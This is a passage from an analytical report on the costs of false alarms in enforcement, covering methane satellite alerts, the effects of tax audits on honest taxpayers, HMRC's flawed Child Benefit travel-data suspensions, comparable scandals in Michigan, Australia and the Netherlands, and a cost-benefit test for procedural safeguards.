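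Low hit rates would be acceptable for such alerts. Suppose a tonne of methane does $1,500 of damage and a site visit costs $1,000. A leak of 100 kilograms an hour does $3,600 of damage a day. If it would otherwise last another ten days, the visit is worthwhile when the chance of finding the leak is above 3 percent. But if the release ended before the alert arrived, the visit prevents nothing. The operator may then find no leak even though the satellite was right, so an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily a false alarm.

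Most alerts get no response. The UN Environment Programme sends satellite detections of large plumes to governments and companies around the world. In October 2025 it reported that the share of alerts receiving a response had risen from 1 to 12 percent in a year. For the other 88 percent, nobody outside the companies can tell how many leaks the operators repaired and how many alerts were wrong.

The US programme would require operators to respond to alerts, but the government has postponed it. In July 2025 the EPA delayed its start by 18 months, and a final rule that December left the extension unchanged, by the agency's description (EPA, 2025). The programme is now due to start in early 2027, so in December 2026 operators have no duty under it to answer an alert. Another rule, in April 2026, loosened requirements only for flares and vent gas (Dewey, 2026, *EPA Finalizes Weakened Standards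 for OOOO Rules*). The administration was expected to propose broader changes, according to *EPA eases ‘discrete’ parts of Biden methane rule* (Guillén, 2026).

The EU's methane regulation, in force since August 2024, puts more weight on operators' own surveys. It requires operators to search for and repair leaks, and provides for a satellite-based system to warn countries about very large emissions. As adopted, it also requires importers of oil, gas and coal to show from January 2027 that producers abroad measure emissions to an equivalent standard. Satellite alerts could help to check those producers' figures, because a producer that reports almost no methane should not have large plumes over its wells.

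### Polluting when nobody is measuring

Firms in the tax model described earlier changed their reports once they knew the audit rule, and polluters can similarly change when they pollute. Many US air-quality monitors have taken a reading only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data and found that the air around these monitors was significantly worse on days without readings. The gap came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in areas at risk of breaching the legal limit. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so they may have helped to coordinate the cuts.

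A plant can make its measured emissions fall sharply by shifting a small share of them to unmonitored days. Suppose a plant emits 100 kilograms a day and is monitored one day in six. If it cuts emissions to 70 kilograms on the monitored day and emits 106 on each of the other five, its total stays at 600 kilograms, but the measured figure falls by 30 percent.

Farmers in northern India burn the stubble left after the rice harvest, despite restrictions. Officials counted the fires with satellites that pass over in the early afternoon. The count fell sharply, but the haze did not clear by a similar amount. In 2024 the NASA scientist Hiren Jethva used images from a South Korean satellite that stays above the same part of the Earth, and found that much of the burning happened later in the day. The Indian research organization iFOREST reported in 2025 that more than 90 percent of large fires in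 Punjab now occurred after 3 pm, up from 3 percent in 2021. An agency that relied on the early-afternoon count would have concluded that its enforcement was working.

Evasion of this kind depends on how long a violation leaves evidence. A farmer can't hide a wheat field for the months it takes to grow, so images every few days are enough to check EU farm payments. Open-pit mines also leave lasting evidence. Saavedra's letters reduced coca growing as well as mining but had no significant effect on deforestation, possibly because loggers remove the timber and leave nothing to confiscate. Fires and gas releases can be over in hours, so a regulator can monitor on random, secret days, which costs almost nothing, or use satellites that watch the same region all day but produce less detailed images.

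## What does a false alarm do to someone who broke no rule?

A farmer who gets a mistaken satellite notice may lose an evening photographing a field, while a small firm can lose much more in a long tax audit. The earlier examples put this burden, *k* in the formula for opening a case, at $200 or $3,198 and assumed that it ended with the check. But wrongly suspected people may also behave differently afterwards, and if they comply less, a false alarm creates some of the violations that the agency wants to prevent. Most of the evidence on this comes from tax, because a tax authority can see what the same person reports before and after an audit.

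### Time, fees and withheld money

Few researchers have measured the burden of an audit on the person audited. The $3,198 estimate for an in-person audit equals about 80 hours of the taxpayer's time at $40 an hour, or fewer hours plus an accountant's fee. In *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement*, Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024) left the "hassle" of a Norwegian audit out of their comparison of audits with letters because they had no estimate of it.

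Mail audits take less of a taxpayer's time, but honest people who don't answer can lose money, as some of the tax-credit claimants in the earlier section probably did. Beer and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that 40 percent of people who receive an IRS mail audit don't respond. Suppose the IRS writes to 1,000 people who owe nothing and proposes $500 of extra tax for each. If 40 percent don't reply and then have to pay, they lose $200,000 in total, an average of $200 for each person contacted, before counting anyone's time. Delay can also hurt families when an agency stops a payment they depend on, as happened to some British Child Benefit claimants.

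The best evidence on businesses comes from 2,508 small corporations that the IRS audited at random. Texas McCombs' *Audits Can Bring Bad News or Benefits to Small Businesses* summarizes the research by Belnap, Hoopes, Maydew and Turk. Companies that had complied survived about as often as unaudited ones, while companies that had underpaid were 2.7 to 12.6 percentage points less likely to survive than unaudited ones, depending on how the researchers measured survival.

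That average combines short and long audits, which had different effects. Compliant companies that went through a lengthy audit were 1.6 to 6.0 percentage points less likely to survive. The IRS chose the companies at random, but not the length of each audit. Audits may take longer at companies with messy accounts, which might have been more likely to fail anyway. Long audits also reduced later revenue, though not wages, employment or investment. Some companies benefited because an audit prompted them to hire a new tax preparer or adopt a structure that lowered their tax.

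Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests* reports that audited firms cut investment. The study does not separate compliant firms from noncompliant ones, so the cut may partly reflect overdue tax that firms had to pay.

### What people report after an audit

Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, studied self-employed Americans whose 2007 tax returns the IRS audited. Their final sample has 2,453 audited and 6,922 unaudited people, although the abstract gives a total of about 7,500. All the audits began before the taxpayers filed their next return, so a reaction could show up in that return.

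The IRS picks returns that look risky, so the average unaudited person is a poor guide to what an audited person would have reported without the audit. The researchers built a better comparison group in four steps:

1. They drew unaudited people whose DIF scores, the IRS's measure of the risk in a return, were spread in much the same way as those of the audited people.
2. They used each person's DIF score, business profitability and taxable income to estimate the chance that the IRS would audit them. Further versions added details such as types of income and expenses.
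3. They compared each audited person with unaudited people who had a similar estimated chance of an audit. They tried four ways of doing this, one of which used the three closest matches.
4. They compared changes in reported income instead of levels, which removes any fixed difference between the two groups.

They also made separate comparisons for people whose audits found they owed more tax and people whose audits did not. The table shows audited people's reported taxable income relative to that of the matched unaudited people.

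| Result of the audit | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax owing | 64% higher | 44% higher |
| No extra tax owing | 15% lower | 21% lower |
| All audited people | 12 to 16% higher | No clear difference |

An agency that looked only at the average would see a modest benefit that faded, but miss the fall among people it had cleared. That fall is estimated at 15 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 30 percent.

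Matching also can't remove every difference between the groups. An experienced IRS employee reviews a return before the agency decides to audit it, and may notice things missing from the data. No one can tell which unaudited people would have passed an audit, so the comparison group for cleared taxpayers probably includes some who would have failed. The years studied also included the financial crisis, when reported incomes fell sharply in both groups.

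### Resentment, or learning how little auditors find?

A cleared taxpayer might report less for several reasons, which have different implications for an agency. Honest people may resent the audit and feel less obliged to pay, which is a harm caused by false alarms. Some cleared people may have been evaders whom the examiner missed, and who learned that they could safely hide more. That harm comes from missed violations, and the remedy is a better audit. Others may have discovered that they had been overpaying, so their lower reports are correct. Taxpayers may also believe that a second audit is unlikely so soon after the first, which researchers call the bomb-crater effect because soldiers were said to shelter in fresh craters.

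The timing gives some support to resentment as the explanation, since a person can resent an audit from the first letter. The fall had already begun when the taxpayers filed their next return, although most of the audits were still open and many taxpayers did not yet know the outcome. But Beer and colleagues conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right.

Laboratory experiments can separate the explanations because the experimenter knows who cheated. In *The Effect of Audit Burden on Subsequent Tax Evasion* (Hageman, LaMothe and Marshall, 2021), American taxpayers recruited online made reporting decisions and went through audits that varied in burden, defined as the costs that fell on honest and dishonest participants alike, excluding any tax or penalty. Burdensome audits increased compliance among participants who had cheated and reduced it among those who had been honest.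 Undetected evasion cannot explain the drop among the honest participants.

An experiment by Collum, Jurney and Marshall, published in an IRS research bulletin (2021), supports the other explanation. Participants earned money and reported it to a tax authority in three rounds. Audits of those who underreported found either all the hidden income or only half. Participants whose audits found half complied less in the next round. A short message about the IRS's mission and the help it offers reduced this effect.

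Both reactions therefore occur in experiments, and both may also occur among the cleared taxpayers in the American data. Because the experiments involved small stakes, they do not show how large the reactions are in real life.

Hageman and colleagues also tested ways to repair the damage to honest participants. An apology seemed to reduce it, but a monetary reward did not. Marshall, quoted in Portland State University's *Sorry Seems to Be the Smartest Word*, suggests that tax agencies could apologize to compliant taxpayers without making their audits less effective. An agency would need to test this on real audits, since a standard apology sent by a computer may not have the same effect. The agency would also sometimes apologize to evaders it had failed to catch.

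### Evidence from Italy and Norway

Italian tax records show no such fall among cleared taxpayers. The records cover self-employed people and sole traders in Lombardy, Lazio and Sicily from 2007 to 2011, including about 16,700 whom the tax agency audited once. Researchers matched the audited taxpayers with unaudited people of the same sex, industry and province and of similar age and income. After an audit, reported income rose by an average of 8.4 percent, or about €2,500 a year.

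An Italian audit notice claims a specific sum, and the taxpayer can send documents to show that the claim is mistaken. In about 11 percent of audits, the agency accepted the evidence and cancelled the claim. These taxpayers' reported income hardly changed afterward, and the small difference could be due to chance. Two reactions may have offset each other, since a mistaken claim may convince people both that audits are more likely and that auditors are less competent than they had thought.

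*Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses random audits in Norway of a single item on the tax return, "other deductions". From 2009 to 2011 the tax administration checked about a tenth of people who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner for this item. It audited 3,476 people and found errors in 36 percent of their claims.

People whose claims contained errors claimed 12 percent less the next year and were still claiming 5 percent less in the fifth year, although almost none had paid a penalty. Hebous and colleagues think many had misunderstood the rules and learned from the correction. *Efficient Targeting of Tax Audits* supports this with random audits of self-employed Danes, after which those who had made honest mistakes complied better and deliberate evaders did not change.

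Audited Norwegians who had claimed correctly showed no significant change in their claims in any of the next six years. In the main estimates, their yearly claims differed from those of unaudited people by at most 400 kroner, compared with an average claim of about 22,000 kroner in the year of the audit. Estimates using a more closely matched comparison group showed higher claims in all six years, by up to about 1,700 kroner in the sixth. The evidence that audits raised later claims is weak, but a small increase is possible.

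### How far do the studies disagree?

None of the three field studies found that people cleared by an audit complied more afterwards. The gains in compliance came from people whose errors the audit had corrected. The studies differ on whether cleared people complied less, and much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the studies measured.

- **The meaning of "cleared".** In the United States, it means that the examiner found no extra tax, which includes evaders whom the examiner missed. In Italy, it means that the agency withdrew a claim. In Norway, it means that the taxpayer could support one deduction, which is much easier to check than the whole income of a business.
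- **The burden of the audit.** Some Norwegians had already supplied enough documents, so the administration cleared them without contacting them. People can hardly resent an audit they never heard about.
- **The choice of taxpayers.** The American and Italian audits mostly targeted suspicious cases, while the Norwegian ones were random. But random selection doesn't always prevent a fall. Beer and colleagues built on a study of random British audits by Gemmell and Ratto, in which cleared taxpayers also reported less afterwards.

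The Norwegian study has the most reliable design, but it covers the lightest kind of audit. It gives good reason to expect that a quick check of one document does little lasting harm. It is much weaker evidence about a full audit of an honest shopkeeper, for which the American estimate is more relevant, though less certain.

### Mail audits and in-person audits

In the 1990s the IRS conducted more than 80 percent of its audits in person, but by 2023 about 85 percent were by mail. A mail audit costs the agency $564 on average, less than a tenth as much as one in person. Automation mainly expands this cheaper kind of contact.

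In later work, Beer and colleagues compared in-person and mail audits using a sample of about 380,000 self-employed people. For the 2014 tax year, the IRS audited more than 3,000 of them in person and almost 14,000 by mail. The researchers gave more weight to unaudited people who resembled the audited ones, based on over 200 facts from tax returns and audit data. They separated audits that began before the person filed the next year's return from those that began afterwards.

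| Type of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported tax up 42% over two years | Up 21% |
| By mail | Down 3%, then down 6% | Up 26% |

Early mail audits, about half of all mail audits, reduced reported tax by $71 in the first year and $127 in the second. Late ones raised it by $1,294 in the first year the taxpayer could react. The average gain across both groups was about $550 per mail audit, close to what the audit costs the IRS. An agency that tracked only that average would have no reason to look for the half of its audits that reduced reported tax.

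An earlier estimate for the same kind of audit, also in the IRS bulletin, was a fall of 6 to 15 percent. The researchers found a weakness in that method by testing it on late audits. It showed a 9 percent rise in reported tax for 2014 before the late mail audits began, even though a person can't react to an audit before it starts.

Nobody knows why only the early mail audits backfire. The drop came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and people who earned more than $70,000. Differences between the issues the IRS raised in early and late audits did not explain it. The estimates don't separate people who owed tax from those who did not, so they can't show whether innocent people reacted worse. Mail audits may be too impersonal for some people to take seriously. In a survey of people the IRS had audited, most of those audited by mail said they had not been audited.

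### Is a letter enough?

An agency can spend even less on contact by asking people to check their own returns. Kotsadam and colleagues tested this with the Norwegian Tax Administration on about 15,000 people who had claimed deductions for the 2017 tax year. A machine-learning model trained on past checks had given them the highest risk scores. The administration randomly assigned a third of them to an audit conducted from its offices, a third to receive a letter and the rest to be treated as usual.

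The letter asked people to review their deductions and told them that "6 out of 10 taxpayers in your situation make mistakes". This was accurate, since the audits corrected 65 percent of the returns. About 11 percent of recipients reduced their claims, or roughly one in six of those who had probably made a mistake. The table gives the average result per person in kroner (about 8.3 to the dollar).

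| | Audit | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in deductions, same year | 29,538 | 3,584 |
| Reduction in deductions, next year | 10,128 | 3,900 |
| Extra tax over both years | 9,123 | 1,721 |
| Cost to the administration | 1,625 | 266 |

The administration collected 5.6 kroner for each krone it spent on audits and 6.5 for each krone it spent on letters. But after costs, an audit brought in about five times as much per person as a letter, so an agency that needs revenue from a fixed group of suspects should audit them.

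Counting the omitted hassle could reverse the small advantage of letters. If an audit costs the average person 1,000 kroner in time and worry, letters remain the cheaper way for society to raise a krone only if they cost the average recipient less than about 240 kroner. They may well cost less than that. However, the administration tells people about an audit only if it finds an error or needs more documents, while everyone in the letter group gets a message that suggests they are probably wrong.

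This matters more if software makes letters almost free and the agency sends them to people it has less reason to suspect. In the trial, about 350 of every 1,000 people contacted had probably made no mistake and about 105 corrected their claims, or about three unnecessary letters per correction. If only 10 percent of recipients had made a mistake and one in six of them corrected their claims, 1,000 letters would bring about 16 corrections and reach 900 people who had done nothing wrong, or about 56 unnecessary letters per correction. The statement about six in ten would also be false.

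A letter can also persuade honest people to give up deductions the law allows. The share of people who claimed more than 1,000 kroner the next year fell by 5 percentage points after the letter and by 12 after the audit. Kotsadam and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from people giving up lawful claims. The random audits in Norway suggest that people did not drop claims that the administration had checked and accepted, but a letter never confirms that a claim is correct. Repeated letters may also lose their effect as people learn to ignore them.

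### Adding the backfire to the cost of a false alarm

If an audit makes an honest person pay less tax later, the lost tax should be counted in *k*. Suppose a self-employed person would normally report $50,000 of taxable income a year and pays tax at 25 percent. Suppose also that the American estimates are right and that the effect in the second year is halfway between those in the first and third. After being cleared, this person reports 15 percent less income in the first year, 18 percent less in the second and 21 percent less in the third, which costs the state $6,750 in total. If all of that loss comes from resentment among honest people, *k* rises from $3,198 to $9,948.

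The same estimates also raise *V*, the value of catching a violation. A person who owes tax reports 64, 54 and 44 percent more afterwards, which brings in another $20,250 and raises *V* for the earlier $20,000 violation to $40,250. The next table shows the case threshold for an audit at its present cost and at a tenth of it, counting a dollar of lost tax the same as a dollar recovered.

| Later behaviour that the agency counts | Audit costs $6,418 | Audit costs $642 |
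|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 17% |
| Gains from people who owed tax | 22% | 9% |
| Those gains and the backfire among cleared people | 33% | 21% |

Counting both effects lowers the threshold from 41 to 33 percent when audits are expensive, but raises it from 17 to 21 percent when they are cheap, because the burden on innocent people is then most of the cost. If cleared people don't change their behaviour, as in Italy and Norway, an agency with cheap audits should accept about ten false alarms per violation among its weakest cases. If the American result is right and resentment explains it, the agency should accept fewer than four. In that case, an apology that prevented half of the fall in later tax would save about $3,400 per honest person audited.

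## What goes wrong when flags are cheap and checking them is not?

A false alarm does more harm when an agency acts on the flag before anyone has checked it. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 families because flight records suggested they had moved abroad. About 60 percent were still entitled to the money. HMRC matched two sets of records without using a learned model, and it says staff, not software, decided on each suspension. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, gives the fullest account in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

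### How the matching worked

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants normally have to live in the UK. HMRC checks this when a claim begins but may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16, so a parent who moves abroad without reporting it can receive the money for years.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, holds the passenger details that airlines send before each flight. HMRC gave it a list of claimants, and the Home Office returned the names of those who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. These records are weak evidence of where someone lives. They include some people who planned to fly but cancelled. They also left out ferries and trains, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. The Home Office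 warned HMRC that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries.

### The pilot

In 2024 HMRC tried the method on a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 of these for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died. Experienced compliance staff then searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, and removed another 527, or 12 percent of the matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended the claimants' payments at once and asked for evidence that they lived in the UK. It found 2,245 of them ineligible, which is 61 percent of the enquiries and 54 percent of the 4,183 matches that staff investigated.

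HMRC treated silence as a violation, as the IRS does in mail audits, and ended payments to people who didn't reply. Appeals overturned about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility, according to *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an article by The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland. If the 2,245 are the findings left after appeals, HMRC had ended payments to about 365 families who were entitled to them.

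The random sample could also have shown how many violations the travel data missed if HMRC had checked some of the 195,738 families without a match, but HMRC investigated only matches.

### What changed in the rollout

HMRC began the wider rollout in August 2025. It had planned to use staff with experience of tax credit enquiries, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgement. For example, a company director may be on a UK payroll while living abroad. In May 2025, a workshop of operational and policy staff had moved the payroll check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped, because HMRC thought it too complicated for newcomers. No senior official was responsible for the whole exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

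The Home Office's search also covered five years instead of one. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had started, because the share of claimants matched was about the same as before. HMRC opened enquiries into some parents over an absence that had ended before their child was born.

HMRC also sent a new, untested form to families who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It wanted more information because some people who move there keep their entitlement under the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU. The form had 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. HMRC believes that most of the families received it.

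As in the pilot, HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that an internal document argued this would prompt people to get in touch. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that a single parent in east Yorkshire, who had no passport and had never been to Spain, thought the letter about her supposed move there was a scam and contacted HMRC only when her money failed to arrive.

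Families had a month to answer, so HMRC could not learn much from one batch of letters before it sent the next. Until mid-September it opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week, but in the week of 20 October it opened 5,240. Calls from claimants rose from 132 to 2,798 a week over the same period. HMRC noticed the problem around mid-October, but in the two weeks from 13 October it opened another 9,839 enquiries, about two fifths of the total. It stopped at the end of the month.

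### Counting the false alarms

The next table compares the pilot and the rollout, using the National Audit Office's counts from April 2026. In the pilot, the payroll check cleared people before HMRC contacted them, but in the rollout it cleared them after their payments had stopped.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
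| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| False alarms per confirmed case, all matches | 0.86 | 1.57 |
| Wrongful suspensions per confirmed case | 0.63 | 1.57 |

In the rollout, HMRC wrongly suspended two and a half times as many eligible families for each ineligible family it found as it had in the pilot. The count of wrongly suspended families depends on who is included, and the National Audit Office's summary figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants with suspended payments appears to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared later.

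If HMRC had run the payroll check first and cleared the same 5,327 families, there would have been 0.98 wrongful suspensions per confirmed case. Moving the check therefore accounts for over 60 percent of the increase.

HMRC initially said the hit rate fell because it had made eligibility easier to prove. After the complaints began, it let people confirm by phone that they were eligible, without sending documents. It also ran a simplified payroll check that tended to favour the claimant. If that is right, some of the apparent false alarms were missed violations. If 54 percent of the resolved matches were ineligible, as in the pilot, HMRC wrongly cleared about 3,400 families, or nearly a quarter of those it cleared.

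The National Audit Office agrees that the phone option probably meant people needed less evidence. But the longer search window may also have brought in more eligible families, and the two explanations would require opposite remedies. HMRC could find out which matters more by rechecking a random sample of the families it cleared by phone.

The error rate was far higher for claimants in Northern Ireland than for the rest. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 of them and found 744 eligible, which is nine false alarms for each confirmed case, according to a letter from its chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). Many people there fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, a journey the Home Office has no record of.

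Interim results were also misleading. By Marks's figures, only 8 percent of the cases closed by the end of November 2025 had ended in a finding of ineligibility, but by July 2026 the share was 39 percent. It rose because eligible families answered quickly, while HMRC took months to decide the other cases. The early results of the IRS's partnership audits have the same bias. In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that almost three quarters of the families had their payments back, as Dunton reported in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (2026), but in March it revised the share who were eligible to about 60 percent.

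### What the 14:1 return left out

After the pilot, HMRC estimated that the exercise would return £14 for every pound it cost. It based this on savings of £389 million over five years and its own costs of £28 million. The figures include some smaller Child Benefit checks. The UK government usually expects work on fraud and error to return at least £3 for every pound spent.

The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, less than half of the £128 million HMRC had expected in the first year. The estimate works out to about £6,300 per ineligible claim, or 2.7 years of payments for a family with two children, so it probably includes payments that HMRC would otherwise have made in later years.

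The costs in the 14:1 figure include HMRC's spending but not the burden on eligible families. The figure also predates the repairs, and HMRC had not yet calculated their cost when the auditors reported. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the rollout, nearly one for each enquiry.

The rollout may still have been worthwhile after counting the families' burden. The £60 million comes to about £4,200 for each wrongly suspended family, more than most of them probably lost. The figure falls to about £850 if a recovered pound is worth only 20 pence to society, as in the earlier tax example, which counts the evader's loss in full. A family with two children whose payments stopped for ten weeks went without £450 until HMRC paid it back. Some families may have missed rent or borrowed at high interest while they waited.

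Moving the payroll check is much harder to defend. Suppose the check takes 15 minutes of an employee's time at £30 an hour. Checking every match first would have cost about £178,000 and spared 5,327 families a suspension, or about £33 per family. HMRC eventually made the check anyway, so it saved little by waiting. It lacked trained staff, but as the earlier calculation showed, a staff shortage is a reason to open fewer enquiries.

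HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress. As of April 2026, it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each, and about one wrongly suspended family in 280 had received any compensation. HMRC nevertheless cites low compensation and few complaints as signs of how claimants fared. It backdated the payments it restored, but it could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. By the end of December, two months after it stopped opening new cases, it had completed 93 percent of its enquiries into eligible families, leaving about 1,000 families still under enquiry.

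### The relaunch

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with a different order of events:

1. Staff check payroll records first and remove anyone who still appears to work in the UK. They also remove people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence.
2. HMRC sends a letter and keeps paying. The family has a month to answer a form of 15 questions, and since April can send evidence online.
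3. If nobody answers, HMRC suspends the payments and allows another month before it decides.

The Home Office's data now cover ferries and trains as well as flights. The month of notice costs little, about £195 of extra benefit for a family with two children, and HMRC can try to recover that if the family proves ineligible. The payroll check does not help people who are self-employed or live on benefits, and The Detail reports that they make up most of the cases.

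HMRC also capped new enquiries at 50 a week, rising to 100 a week from the second half of April. Answers take a month to arrive, so under these caps a fault in the process would affect a few hundred families before HMRC could notice it, instead of more than ten thousand.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries, more than twice as many as a steady 100 a week would have produced. It had closed about 650, and almost half of those ended in a finding of ineligibility. Marks compares this with 39 percent in the first rollout, but that figure includes families whom the payroll check cleared, and HMRC now removes such families before it opens an enquiry. Without them, the first rollout's share was 51 percent. The early results therefore do not yet show that targeting has improved beyond the effect of restoring the payroll check. The share found ineligible may still rise, because eligible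 families' enquiries tend to close first.

Marks expects the savings to fall below the £350 million the government had forecast. To limit the loss, HMRC and the Home Office propose to extend the search period again, this time with a safeguard against opening enquiries into absences that predate the claim.

Parliament's Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier" in November 2025. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, published a wider report on data analytics and fraud in March 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) reports that the committee called the public sector's use of data analytics "underdeveloped". The committee was also concerned that the government was not doing enough to assure the public that it used data analytics appropriately. It then opened an inquiry into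 the Child Benefit exercise, and its *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) invited evidence until 3 July. The National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep trying new methods, but to decide first how much risk to eligible people it will accept.

### Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency launched software called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claims with employers' records, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks to look for unreported income. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that they no longer used. Claimants had ten days to show that they had not committed fraud, and the system could treat a failure to reply as fraud. Until 2015 it made many fraud findings without any human decision. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of four times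 the amount, and could take wages and tax refunds to collect it. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone, and found 93 percent of them wrong. The state refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. People had to explain any difference, often with payslips several years old. If they could not, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work and drew benefits for the other six months. Her income while on benefits was zero, but averaging puts it at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she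 appears to owe money. Officials acknowledged in 2017 that about one in five people who received the first letters owed nothing once they had explained the difference. That figure understates the problem, because the government conceded in court in 2019 that averaging alone was not a legal basis for a debt. A settlement approved in 2021 was worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and covered more than 400,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

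The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and asked parents to prove their costs later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand but did not learn why the model had selected them. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. A parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay the full year's benefit, possibly tens of thousands of euros. This all-or-nothing rule, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019, caused much of the harm regardless of what the software flagged. No reliable error rate exists, but the government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offers each at least €30,000. The government of the day resigned over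 the scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice".

### What the four cases share

In each case the agency moved much of the checking onto the people it had flagged. A computer could find a mismatch in moments, but the family then had to gather payslips, bank statements or childcare receipts, or lose money. The evidence behind the flags was also weaker than it looked, because three of the agencies used a record kept for another purpose in place of the fact they needed, such as a booking in place of a journey or an average in place of a week's actual pay. Only the person accused could then supply the missing fact.

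The cases differ most in what happened after a wrong flag. HMRC withheld money that it later repaid in full, while Michigan added a fourfold penalty and the Dutch authority could demand a whole year's benefit. The flags also differed in accuracy. About two in five of HMRC's suspensions in the rollout correctly identified ineligible families, but only 7 percent of the automatic fraud findings that Michigan reviewed were correct. HMRC's pilot had shown that its data could support a useful first screen, whereas Robodebt's averaging could not establish a debt.

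Learned models played little part, since only the Dutch authority used one. Its officials reviewed the applications that the model selected, but this gave parents little protection. The officials did not know why the model had selected an application, and they read the law as requiring them to reclaim the full amount over small gaps in the paperwork.

HMRC also corrected its mistakes much sooner. It changed its process within about a month of the first signs of trouble, partly because it tracked calls from claimants and partly because journalists were reporting individual cases. Michigan's system made automatic findings for almost two years, Robodebt lasted about four, and Dutch parents waited longer still. Yet by the time HMRC stopped, it had suspended payments to more than 14,000 eligible families.

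## Which safeguards are worth more when detection is cheap?

HMRC now asks families for evidence before it stops their payments. In the United States, courts use a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide whether an agency owes people that kind of protection.

George Eldridge received federal disability benefits. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his health collected medical reports and wrote to him that he seemed to have recovered. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge answered that it already had enough, and his payments ended that summer without a hearing. He sued, and the Court ruled 6 to 2 that the Constitution did not entitle him to a hearing first. Its test, which Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge* quotes, weighs three factors:

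1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure gets the decision wrong, and how much a further safeguard would help
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

### The test as an inequality

An agency can use the same comparison to choose its own safeguards. Let *N* be the number of flags in a year, *e* the share of flags that would end in a wrongful sanction without the safeguard, *r* the share of those errors that the safeguard prevents, and *H* the harm that each error does. On the cost side, *F* is the fixed cost of setting the safeguard up, *m* the cost of applying it to one flag, and *d* the average loss per flag from violations that it delays or lets through. The safeguard is worth having when

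*N* × *e* × *r* × *H* > *F* + *N* × (*m* + *d*).

Suppose a records check prevents half of all wrongful sanctions, each of which does $300 of harm. The check costs $100,000 to set up, and *d* is $5.

| Flags a year | Share that would end in a wrongful sanction | Cost per flag | Harm prevented | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | $10 | $60,000 | $130,000 |
| 20,000 | 20% | $10 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
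| 20,000 | 40% | $10 | $1,200,000 | $400,000 |
| 20,000 | 40% | $2 | $1,200,000 | $240,000 |

Cheap detection produces more flags, which spreads a safeguard's fixed cost over more cases. It also brings in weaker flags, which raises *e*, and software that does part of the check lowers *m*. But more flags don't help if running the safeguard costs more per flag than the harm it prevents. At a 20 percent error rate this check prevents $30 of harm per flag, so if it cost $40 per flag to run, every extra flag would add $10 to the loss.

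The hardest number to find is *e*. According to the opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, reproduced on FindLaw, the two sides quoted reversal rates from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of the decisions people appealed after a first reconsideration. If every reversal came at that later stage, only about 56 people in 1,000 appealed that far, and nobody knows how many of the other 944 lost their benefits wrongly. Between 30 and 40 percent of appealed cases involved fresh medical examinations, so a reversal could reflect new evidence rather than an original mistake. An agency can get a better estimate by rechecking a random sample of people who never appealed.

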